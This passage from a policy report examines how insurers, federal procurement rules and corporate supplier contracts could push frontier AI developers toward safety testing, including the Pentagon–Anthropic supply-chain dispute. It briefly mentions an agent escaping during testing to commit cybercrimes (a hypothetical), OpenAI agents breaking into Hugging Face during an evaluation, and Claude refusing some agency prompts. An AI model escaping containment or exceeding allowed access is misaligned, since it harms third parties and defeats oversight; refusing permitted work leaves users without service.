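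Neither figure shows how many businesses have lost cover. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. AIG told regulators it had no plans to use its exclusion. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to buy elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Some of the proposed wording is very broad, though. W.R. Berkley filed a clause that excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's unsupported allegation could remove the defendant's cover.

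A few insurers sell policies written specifically for AI. Munich Re and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) each offer limits of up to $50 million, and Armilla, a specialist firm, offers up to $25 million. Some of these policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain, according to Bloomberg Law. The black-box exclusion could defeat the purpose of insuring a frontier model, because even its developer cannot fully explain how it behaves.

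Available insurance limits are small compared with the largest developers' potential liabilities. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to insure a catastrophe. According to the National Law Review, it also told investors that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

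### Regulation by withdrawal

CSIS argues that insurers have become the most important de facto regulators of AI use in the United States, and that they are "regulating by withdrawal". By its account, insurers of earlier technologies eventually offered to cover businesses that adopted certain safeguards. With AI, most insurers have sought exclusions without making a similar offer. CSIS writes that for many American businesses, an activity that nobody will insure is effectively prohibited.

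It explains the withdrawal with nine criteria for insurability that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied them to generative AI in 2025 and found that it failed three. CSIS consistently names the maximum possible loss and insurers' lack of information as two of the three, but gives the third as average loss in one place and loss frequency in another.

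The maximum loss is a problem because insurers rely on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time, and a fault in one widely used model could harm thousands of policyholders at once. The size of an ordinary loss is also hard to predict. Air Canada had to pay 812 Canadian dollars for its chatbot's false statement, while Google faces the $110 million defamation claim over the same basic kind of error.

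CSIS has good evidence that insurers are preparing to withdraw, but it goes too far in claiming that they already regulate AI more than anyone else. Businesses still have a lot of silent cover, and the frontier developers keep releasing models with insurance that covers only a fraction of their possible liabilities. A small company that uses their models is less able to operate uninsured, because its customers may insist on insurance and one large claim could bankrupt it. So insurers' withdrawal may slow AI adoption long before it changes how frontier developers test their models.

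### The AIUC-1 standard

AIUC offers the kind of bargain that CSIS wants. A company that sells an AI agent must be certified against AIUC-1, a standard for agent safety and reliability, before it can buy AIUC's insurance. Outside evaluators then test the agent every quarter. A company that loses its certification no longer meets the condition for cover, so the tests have a commercial consequence even though no law requires them. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

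Frequent testing matters because developers often update their systems, so a test from January may reveal little about the agent that customers use in June. AIUC has a conflict of interest in judging its own standard because easy certification attracts customers, although whoever backs its policies loses money if certified agents cause many claims. Public claims data is too limited to show whether certified agents cause fewer accidents than others.

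The AIUC-1 standard covers agents that businesses deploy, so a company can be certified without showing whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. Government testers measure that kind of danger. But CSIS, which describes the AI insurance market in detail, mentions no insurer that asks for results from CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute, and it does not mention them in its account of AIUC-1 either.

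CAISI's test results could be valuable to an insurer. In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers could not evaluate frontier models, because developers restrict access to some of them and the best models already score near the maximum on public tests. CAISI has access that insurers lack, including to versions with safeguards removed. An insurer could make cover depend on CAISI's findings if the testing agreement and secrecy rules let the developer share them. A bad result would then carry a financial penalty, which CAISI cannot impose itself. But developers might become less willing to give CAISI access, because the testing agreements are voluntary.

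### When insurance makes companies more careful

Insurance can also make companies less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. A developer with $50 million of cover doesn't pay for the first $50 million of harm it causes, apart from any deductible, so it has less reason to prevent that harm. Trout, who works at AIUC but writes that the company did not fund his article, sets out the conditions under which an insurer's efforts outweigh moral hazard.

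His model is easiest to follow in symbols. Let *D* be the amount by which a company's care falls short of what would be best for society before it buys insurance. Moral hazard increases the shortfall by *M*, and the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions reduce it by *R*. With insurance, the shortfall is

*D* + *M* − *R*.

Insurance therefore makes the company more careful only if *R* is larger than *M*. Pressure from an insurer is also unnecessary if *D* is zero, because courts and customers already give the company enough reason to take care.

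One common reason companies take too little care is that they cannot lose more than they own. Trout asks whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion in damages, which he treats as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. He concludes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could, smaller start-ups could not, and Anthropic and OpenAI might manage by raising more money. After Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, worth about $79 billion, inability to pay is an even weaker explanation for any lack of care on its part.

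Trout thinks other causes matter more. A developer pays for safety research in advance, but its rivals can use the results. A serious accident at one company would damage every developer's reputation, so a careless developer bears only part of the harm it causes. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident, especially about disasters that have never happened.

These problems are worst for rare, severe accidents that harm people who are not customers. Customers who get bad answers can switch to a competitor, but a stranger whose computers an AI agent breaks into has no such power over the developer. One of Trout's examples is a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. Seven months after he published the article, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, though they caused much less damage than he had in mind.

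Research on pollution insurance broadly supports this distinction. Trout cites studies finding that insuring companies against frequent, minor pollution sometimes led to more of it, while insurance against severe accidents such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks tended to reduce harm. A severe accident can threaten the insurer's survival, so the insurer has a strong reason to inspect.

Insurers also make more effort when they cover a few large customers than thousands of small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention from insurers. But existing policies almost always exclude failures of critical infrastructure and nuclear or radiological harm, so the market offers AI developers little cover for the accidents where Trout expects insurance to do the most good.

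### Electrical safety, cyber insurance and nuclear power

Underwriters Laboratories is the most encouraging precedent. Fire insurers funded it in the 1890s to investigate the hazards of electricity, write standards and certify products, as Trout and colleagues describe. Fire underwriters also founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. Its model codes began as private standards, then gained a commercial penalty and later a legal one. They have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them, but according to CSIS, governments almost always do, partly because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its codes and set prices accordingly.

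Electrical products were much easier to insure than frontier models are. Fires happened often enough for insurers to learn what caused them, and an engineer could overload a wire in a laboratory to see whether it burned. A certified lamp also stayed the same after it left the factory. Insurers have no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and developers can change a model after certification.

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison to AI, and its record is mixed. Insurers began selling it in the late 1990s, excluded many digital losses from ordinary policies, and took about 20 years to build a large separate market. Riedenstein says insurers' concern about cyberattacks made multi-factor authentication standard practice. She cites no figures to show that insurers caused the change, though at least one insurer, Travelers, asked about the practice on its application form.

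In a 2025 study, the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurance had largely failed to improve security. According to CSIS's summary, insurers competed by offering lower prices and broader cover, set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped to finance more attacks. CSIS accepts most of this criticism but says the insurers had no common standards, no shared incident data and no way to see inside customers' systems. It wants AI insurers to have all three from the start. These gaps plausibly explain the failure, but an insurer with better information could still compete for customers by setting weaker safety requirements.

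In 2022, Schwarcz and the insurance scholar Kenneth Abraham made a more general case against regulation by insurance. According to Trout, they argued that competition discourages insurers from investing in safety. Suppose an insurer spends $5 million helping a developer reduce its risk. A rival that spent nothing can then offer the now safer developer a lower premium and take its business. Liability insurers also profit when customers avoid paying damages, whether or not anyone is safer. Trout cites a study of employment insurance that found insurers mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits.

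Trout accepts that insurers often fail in these ways, but argues that the problem is smaller when one specialist insurer covers a whole industry, because no rival can benefit from its work. Members of a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, also have a reason to put pressure on a careless member, because they pay for one another's accidents. Trout adds that stricter and clearer liability rules would leave insurers less to gain from legal manoeuvres.

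His main example is American nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers operators' liability to the public, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on the results. Operators already had this insurance when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, so expert underwriting did not prevent the industry's worst American accident.

After the accident the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams, including staff from other companies' plants, to review how each plant is run. They also formed a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to the plants and the cost of long shutdowns. An operator must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and NEIL uses INPO's reviews when it decides whom to cover and what to charge. A poor review can therefore cost an operator money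 as well as embarrass it in front of its peers.

INPO and NEIL show that an industry can attach a financial penalty to its own inspections, but they had help from the government. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can revoke a plant's licence, and INPO once got two senior executives at a plant's owner removed by giving the commission damaging information. The industry also has around a hundred reactors at known sites, and their owners compete much less fiercely than AI developers do. The Accord's signatories have no comparable regulator to support them and have not formed a mutual insurer.

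### Proposals to make AI insurable

Trout does not expect developers to buy enough insurance voluntarily, or insurers to offer it. He proposes that legislators require the few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. Under his proposal, insurers could not exclude critical infrastructure failures or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. A developer could not meet the requirement with a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because a captive is unlikely to challenge its owner's decisions.

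A discount for safety testing would be worth much more because the required cover is so large. At the invented rates used earlier, an audited developer would save $100 million a year on $2 billion of cover, five times the cost of the audit. Trout contrasts this with a law that requires many businesses to carry about $100 million of general AI cover. Under that law, insurers would spread their attention across thousands of customers, probably exclude catastrophes, and wait for claims before working out what was dangerous.

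Trout acknowledges that insurers would probably refuse to offer $2 billion policies. He wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten to make insurers form a joint pool if the developers don't. A mutual could also organise shared safety research. He suggests that the mandate could protect developers from antitrust claims for cooperating on safety, though legislators would probably have to write that protection into the law explicitly. No insurer has enough experience of AI catastrophes to set an accurate premium, but Trout argues that insurers have priced other rare risks reasonably well once they knew what to look for.

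The plan depends on a new statute. In their earlier opinion article, Trout and his colleagues emphasised how markets could reward safe developers, but his longer analysis implies that, for the worst accidents, markets will do this only if a legislature creates the demand.

CSIS makes four proposals, some of which governments could carry out under existing law:

1. NIST would run a database of AI incidents. Companies could report routine problems anonymously and with some legal protection, as American pilots do for near misses, and a new law would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
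2. State insurance commissioners would form a working group with federal officials to limit overly broad exclusions, map the gaps in cover, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's imposed a similar rule for cyber risks from 2019.
3. Congress would prepare a federal backstop for catastrophes. A July 2026 report by AIUC and other organisations suggests that private cover should pay roughly the first $500 million and an industry fund the next tens of billions, before any public money.
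4. Governments would license independent organisations to verify AI systems, and CAISI and NIST would help to agree the standards they use.

The database and the standards would do the most to help insurers tell careful developers from careless ones. The backstop would mainly make insurance available, and could increase moral hazard if developers expected taxpayers to cover the worst losses. The CSIS proposal would reduce that risk by making the industry pay first.

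Abraham and another insurance scholar, Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that worries about whether AI is insurable would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They pointed out that existing policies pay some AI claims and predicted that a separate market would develop, as one did for cyber risks. CSIS replies that better information would bring that market years sooner, and that a backstop would cost nothing if nobody needed it. But the history of cyber insurance shows that a larger market would not necessarily be a safer one.

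The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own licensed verifiers will look for lenient ones, as issuers of mortgage securities did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS answers that the verifiers would need a public licence and could not own shares in the companies they check. Its paper received funding from Fathom, the non-profit that developed the verifier model. Even under those rules, verifiers would still want to be hired again. An insurer has a better reason to reject a lenient report because its own money is at risk, and it could apply the same scrutiny to the auditors that the Accord's signatories choose for themselves.

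## How government purchasing turns guidance into contract terms

Like an insurer, a government agency can demand safety testing by refusing to sign a contract without it. It doesn't need a new AI statute to do this, because Congress has already given agencies wide authority to decide what they buy and on what terms.

The process often begins with voluntary guidance. Officials copy it into a solicitation, the document that invites companies to bid, so a company that ignores it cannot win. The requirement then becomes a clause in the winner's contract, and the winner certifies that it complies. If the certification is false, the agency can terminate the contract and bar the company from new ones, usually for up to three years. The Justice Department can also sue for fraud.

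If an agency bought AI models only from developers that had given CAISI 30 days to test them before release, a developer that withheld a model would lose the sale. CAISI's testing agreements carry no such penalty. If an executive falsely certified that the test had taken place, the company could be sued. This requirement would not bind a developer that sold nothing to the government.

### From NIST guidance to defence contracts

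Cybersecurity requirements for defence contractors have gone through every stage of this process. NIST published Special Publication 800-171 in June 2015 to explain how companies should protect sensitive but unclassified government information, such as drawings of a weapon part. Since a 2016 revision, the Pentagon has applied 110 requirements from it, including multi-factor authentication and records of who used a system.

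| Date | Step | New duty for the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | NIST publishes SP 800-171 | None |
| August 2015 | The Pentagon puts it into contract clause 252.204-7012 | Follow the guidance, with a final deadline later set at 31 December 2017 |
| November 2020 | New clauses require a score | Assess itself and report the result to the Pentagon |
| November 2025 | The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) enters contracts | Hold the required CMMC status to win the contract |
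| November 2026 | Scheduled second phase of CMMC | Pass an outside assessment for many contracts |

The 2015 clause also required contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and to impose the same duties on subcontractors that handled the information. But for years the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors' own assurances that they were complying. In 2019 its inspector general audited a group of contractors and found they had not consistently put the required protections in place.

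CMMC was the Pentagon's response. Companies that handle only basic contract information assess themselves against 15 requirements. Those with more sensitive information must meet all 110 requirements, and many need a three-year certificate from an accredited outside assessor. For the most sensitive work, government assessors check a further 24 requirements. A senior executive must affirm every year that the company still complies. The Pentagon estimated that the outside assessment and the affirmations would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years, not counting the security measures.

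It took more than ten years to get from published guidance to routine outside checks. An AI testing requirement that took as long would support Ferguson's warning that regulators fall behind the technology. The Pentagon also had a list of specific requirements, which AI buyers lack. An assessor can check, for example, whether a company uses multi-factor authentication. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework mostly describes good processes, so a contractor could claim to follow it without committing to any particular test.

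### The False Claims Act

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to punish suppliers who cheated the Union army. A company breaks it by knowingly submitting a false claim for government money or making a false statement that matters to the payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an executive who signs a certification without checking it can make the company liable.

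The company owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each false claim. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agency paid $10 million for software that was worth only $8 million without the promised security, and that the company sent 40 invoices, each counted as a false claim. The company would owe $6 million, three times the $2 million loss, plus more than $560,000 in penalties.

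Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep between 15% and 30% of what it recovers. This raises *p* in the compliance condition, because employees who notice a breach have a financial reason to act on it. The Justice Department began a campaign against false cybersecurity claims in October 2021, and several settlements followed.

| Company | Settlement | Sum | Allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
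| Aerojet Rocketdyne | July 2022 | $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance with security requirements in federal contracts |
| Penn State University | October 2024 | $1.25 million | Failed to meet requirements in Pentagon and NASA contracts |
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | Reported a false security score and did not promptly correct it |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | Used a system that did not meet the requirements for defence work |
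| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September 2025 | $875,000 | Reported a false score and neglected basic protections |

The MORSECORP case shows how much the written score helped the government. The company told the Pentagon in January 2021 that it had scored 104 out of 110. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the score at −142, on a scale that goes down to −203. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. The government could prove the number was wrong without showing that hackers had stolen anything, whereas a negligence claim requires an injury.

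The sums are small for a company the size of Raytheon, and most of the defendants settled without admitting liability. The Supreme Court made these cases harder in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) by holding that a false statement must be material to the government's decision to pay. If officials know that a supplier has skipped a requirement and pay anyway, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that added an AI testing clause and then never asked for the results would weaken its own fraud case.

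### What buyers of AI currently require

Two White House budget office memoranda from April 2025, M-25-21 and M-25-22, set government-wide rules for using and buying AI. A system is "high-impact" if its output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, and the contract must let the agency do so. Agency officials can grant waivers, and the rules exempt national-security systems. The test is meant to show whether a system does its job, such as sorting benefit claims correctly, and does not cover whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power station.

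A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, requires contracts for large language models to include two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Vendors must supply documents such as model cards and acceptable-use policies. The requirement came from an executive order against "woke AI", which shows that a president can write demands about a model's behaviour into federal contracts within months. No comparable federal order makes a CAISI test a condition of sale.

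The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, proposed its own AI clause on 6 March 2026. According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, the clause would apply to AI that a company provides to the government and to AI that the company uses while performing the contract. The second category is much larger, since it could include a chatbot that a consultancy uses to draft its reports. The draft would also give the government a licence to use the AI for any lawful government purpose. After companies objected, GSA postponed the clause to a later contract update and took comments until 3 April, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

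Later in March, GSA and CAISI agreed to collaborate on AI evaluation. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes guidelines for assessing AI before deployment and tools for measuring its performance afterwards, both intended for USAi, a platform where federal employees can try models from several developers. According to MeriTalk, CAISI will choose benchmarks, test models in real federal workflows and write checklists for agencies to use themselves. GSA says the aim is to help agencies adopt AI "faster, more securely, and with greater confidence". The announcement mentions no duty for vendors to submit a model and no advantage for those that do, but GSA and CAISI are producing the kind of specific test that a contract clause would need.

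A March 2026 order from California Governor Gavin Newsom gave state officials 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that sell AI to the state. Vendors would attest to and explain their policies against illegal content, harmful bias, and violations of civil rights and free speech. Officials would check these statements, but the order does not require a government body to test the models.

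| Instrument | Status | Testing by a government body |
|---|---|---|
| Federal memoranda, 2025 | In force for agencies | Required of the buying agency for high-impact uses; no CAISI test required |
| GSA contract clause | Proposed in March 2026, then postponed | No CAISI test required in the draft |
| GSA and CAISI partnership | Signed in March 2026 | CAISI helps agencies to test; vendors gain no stated reward |
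| California's order | Certifications to be developed from March 2026 | Absent; vendors attest to their own policies |

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

The federal government has used its purchasing power over a frontier developer most forcefully in a dispute with Anthropic, where it tried to remove a restriction. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for military customers permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's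 prompts or block a prohibited use, so these limits existed only in the contract.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. Hegseth was turning a policy into a contract term, as his predecessors had done with NIST's security guidance.

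Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the limits unacceptable.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later noted that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential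 to it. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two statutes. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

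### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon has a serious argument that soldiers who plan an operation around a model need to know it will work and cannot stop to discuss the supplier's terms. Michael claimed that Anthropic had offered to grant exceptions to its limits by telephone in real time. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for weapons development or managing battles, and asked, "who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" His list of restricted uses is longer than the two restrictions that Lin found in dispute. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a think tank close to the administration argues that a company may decline the government's business but should not keep control over how the military lawfully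 uses a product it depends on.

This is a good reason to choose another supplier, and nobody in the case disputed that the Pentagon could do so. The courts had to decide whether the Pentagon could also exclude Anthropic from other companies' defence work as a security risk.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March, because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. Judge Lin (2026) issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended the measures before her but left the Pentagon free to use other AI providers. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It gave more weight to the military's choices during an active conflict than to what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic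 PBC v. United States Department of War*. The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
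| Result | Designation set aside; permanent injunction | Exclusion upheld |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic and had denied it due process. The Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. She also held that the statute gave Hegseth no power to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

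The Act covers the risk that a supplier might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The D.C. Circuit majority held that Anthropic's training of Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Under this reading, a supplier's motive is irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the Act, like the other statute, required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

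The majority relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had allegedly said that a possible military operation would break its terms. Lin had treated similar evidence differently. She found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude when it refused some prompts, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation. The majority argued more persuasively that a court should not require the military to wait for a failure in combat before acting on a reasonable worry.

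Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government "only had to win once". The California ruling protects Anthropic from the wider ban, but the Pentagon can still order contractors to remove Claude from their work for it. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the Pentagon asked contractors earlier in the year to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products, though they need not certify this without written direction from a contracting officer. A contractor that knowingly made a false certification could face the same fraud law used against MORSECORP.

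The Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remained in force on 20 November, when Michael spoke to CNBC.

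### Pressure to loosen a commitment

The Pentagon asked Anthropic to loosen its limits on use, and nothing in the court record suggests that the Pentagon objected to safety testing. But the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to other safeguards. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that agencies might now use the Act against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs. For example, a model trained to refuse questions about dangerous pathogens might also refuse a government laboratory that has good reason to ask them. Developers can reduce this risk by making special versions for government, as Anthropic did, but the ruling still gives them a reason to promise fewer restrictions.

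OpenAI's experience suggests that the Pentagon will accept some limits. OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits sound very similar to the restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop. The important difference may be who decides whether a use breaks them. Amodei, who runs a rival company and so is not a neutral judge, dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

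### How much leverage a buyer has

A buyer's leverage over a supplier depends on how much the supplier needs its business. A machine shop that earns 80% of its revenue from defence work will probably pay for a CMMC assessment, because refusing could close the company. Anthropic could afford to lose its agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year. That was less than 1% of the company's annual revenue, which it said in February 2026 was running at about $14 billion.

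Hegseth's wider ban was a much greater threat because it also used the purchasing power of every defence contractor. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated this estimate as unrebutted. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic still kept its two restrictions, and investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. But the March injunction had blocked the widest measures within a month, so nobody knows whether Anthropic could have withstood all of them for a year.

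The Pentagon needed Anthropic too, and continuing to use its models made it hard for the Pentagon to convince the company otherwise. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. The NSA reportedly began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April, while the government was defending the designation in court.

The government's share of a developer's revenue matters less when the condition is cheap to meet. Suppose that giving CAISI early access to a model for testing costs a developer $2 million, and its federal contracts bring in $20 million of profit (invented figures). The developer would gain by accepting the test even if those contracts were a tiny part of its business. A federal clause could plausibly make pre-release testing a condition of sale, especially for developers that already have testing agreements. It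 would be far less likely to make a developer honour a promise to pause, which costs much more to keep.

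## How corporate buyers pass requirements to their suppliers

Private companies buy far more AI than government agencies do, and any of them can make safety testing a condition of the purchase. But many buy software that a vendor has built on a frontier developer's model, so they have to go through at least one other company to ask questions about the model, or to seek a remedy if the answers are false.

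### One question in a hypothetical supply chain

Suppose a bank wants software that drafts replies to customers' complaints. The vendor has 200 employees and builds the software on a model from a developer that has a testing agreement with CAISI. The bank would pay the vendor $2 million a year, and the vendor pays the developer $300,000 a year to use the model. (The companies, dates and figures in this example are all invented.)

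The bank asks in its supplier questionnaire whether a government body tested the underlying model before its public release. The vendor doesn't know, so it asks the developer's sales team. The sales team replies that CAISI tested the model in February, a month before release, and the vendor answers "yes".

At this stage, nobody has a reliable remedy if the vendor's answer is false. The bank might sue for misrepresentation, but many software contracts state that the written agreement replaces anything either side said earlier, which makes such a claim harder to win. The bank's lawyers therefore put the answer into the contract as a representation, which makes the testing promise enforceable for the first time, by the bank against the vendor. The developer still owes the bank nothing, because the two have no contract.

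The vendor does not want to be liable for another company's statement. It could promise only that the answer is true as far as it knows, but then the bank would have no claim if the vendor had honestly repeated a false statement. It could instead ask the developer to make a matching representation to it. If the developer agrees, the vendor can enforce that promise against the developer, the only company in the chain that decides whether CAISI gets the model.

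The answer will also go out of date. If the developer replaces the model in June with a version that CAISI has not tested, the February test does not cover the software the bank is using. So the contract requires the vendor to report any change of model within ten days and to state whether a government body tested the new version. A flow-down clause requires the vendor to impose the same duty on the developer.

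| Stage | Who can enforce the promise | Against whom | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreement | CAISI | Developer | Ending the agreement |
| Answered questionnaire | The bank, with difficulty | Vendor | Damages for misrepresentation |
| Representation in the bank's contract | The bank | Vendor | Termination or damages |
| Matching representation to the vendor | The vendor | Developer | Termination or damages |
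| Duty to report changes | The bank, then the vendor | The next company in the chain | Termination or damages |

In September the bank learns that CAISI received the model only after its release. The bank ends the contract and spends $5 million replacing the software. Each contract caps liability at one year's fees, a common limit in the software industry. The bank can therefore recover at most $2 million from the vendor, and the vendor at most $300,000 from the developer. In the compliance condition, the developer's *L* from this contract is only $300,000 plus the lost business, although its false answer cost the bank $5 million. If 100 similar vendors had relied on the same answer and each recovered $300,000, the developer would owe $30 million.

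Damages also depend on how much the bank lost. If the software worked well and the bank kept it, a court might award very little for the missing test. The right to cancel would then be the bank's best threat, provided it could do without the software.

### What the standard questionnaires ask

Large buyers usually start from standard questions so that they don't have to write their own and suppliers don't have to answer hundreds of different lists. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, released the current version of its AI questionnaire in June 2026. The *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) covers governance, security, privacy and resilience. One of the underlying controls is to "implement model integrity checks", which can reveal whether someone has tampered with a model.

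The questions follow the AI Controls Matrix, a longer list of safeguards. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that the current version has 247 control objectives in 18 areas. One area covers the security of the model, including the governance of its training data. According to Tripwire, a security company, the matrix also calls for regular assessments of an AI system's ethical, social, legal and security effects. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* reports that some controls are assigned to the company that provides the model, some to the customer and others to both. A vendor can therefore answer for its own software and refer the bank to the model's developer for the rest.

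The control closest to the bank's question is "Independent Assessments" in Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*. In the alliance's older matrix for cloud services, the control of that name requires an independent audit at least once a year, and an ordinary security audit satisfies it. If the AI version works the same way, a truthful "yes" would not show that anyone had measured whether the model could break into computers.

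Shared Assessments, a membership organisation that grew out of a project by large American banks and accounting firms, offers a rival questionnaire called Standardized Information Gathering (SIG). Buyers select from a large library of questions about a supplier's security, privacy and resilience, and recent editions also cover AI. Shared Assessments sells the SIG under licence, so the public can't readily check whether any question concerns government testing.

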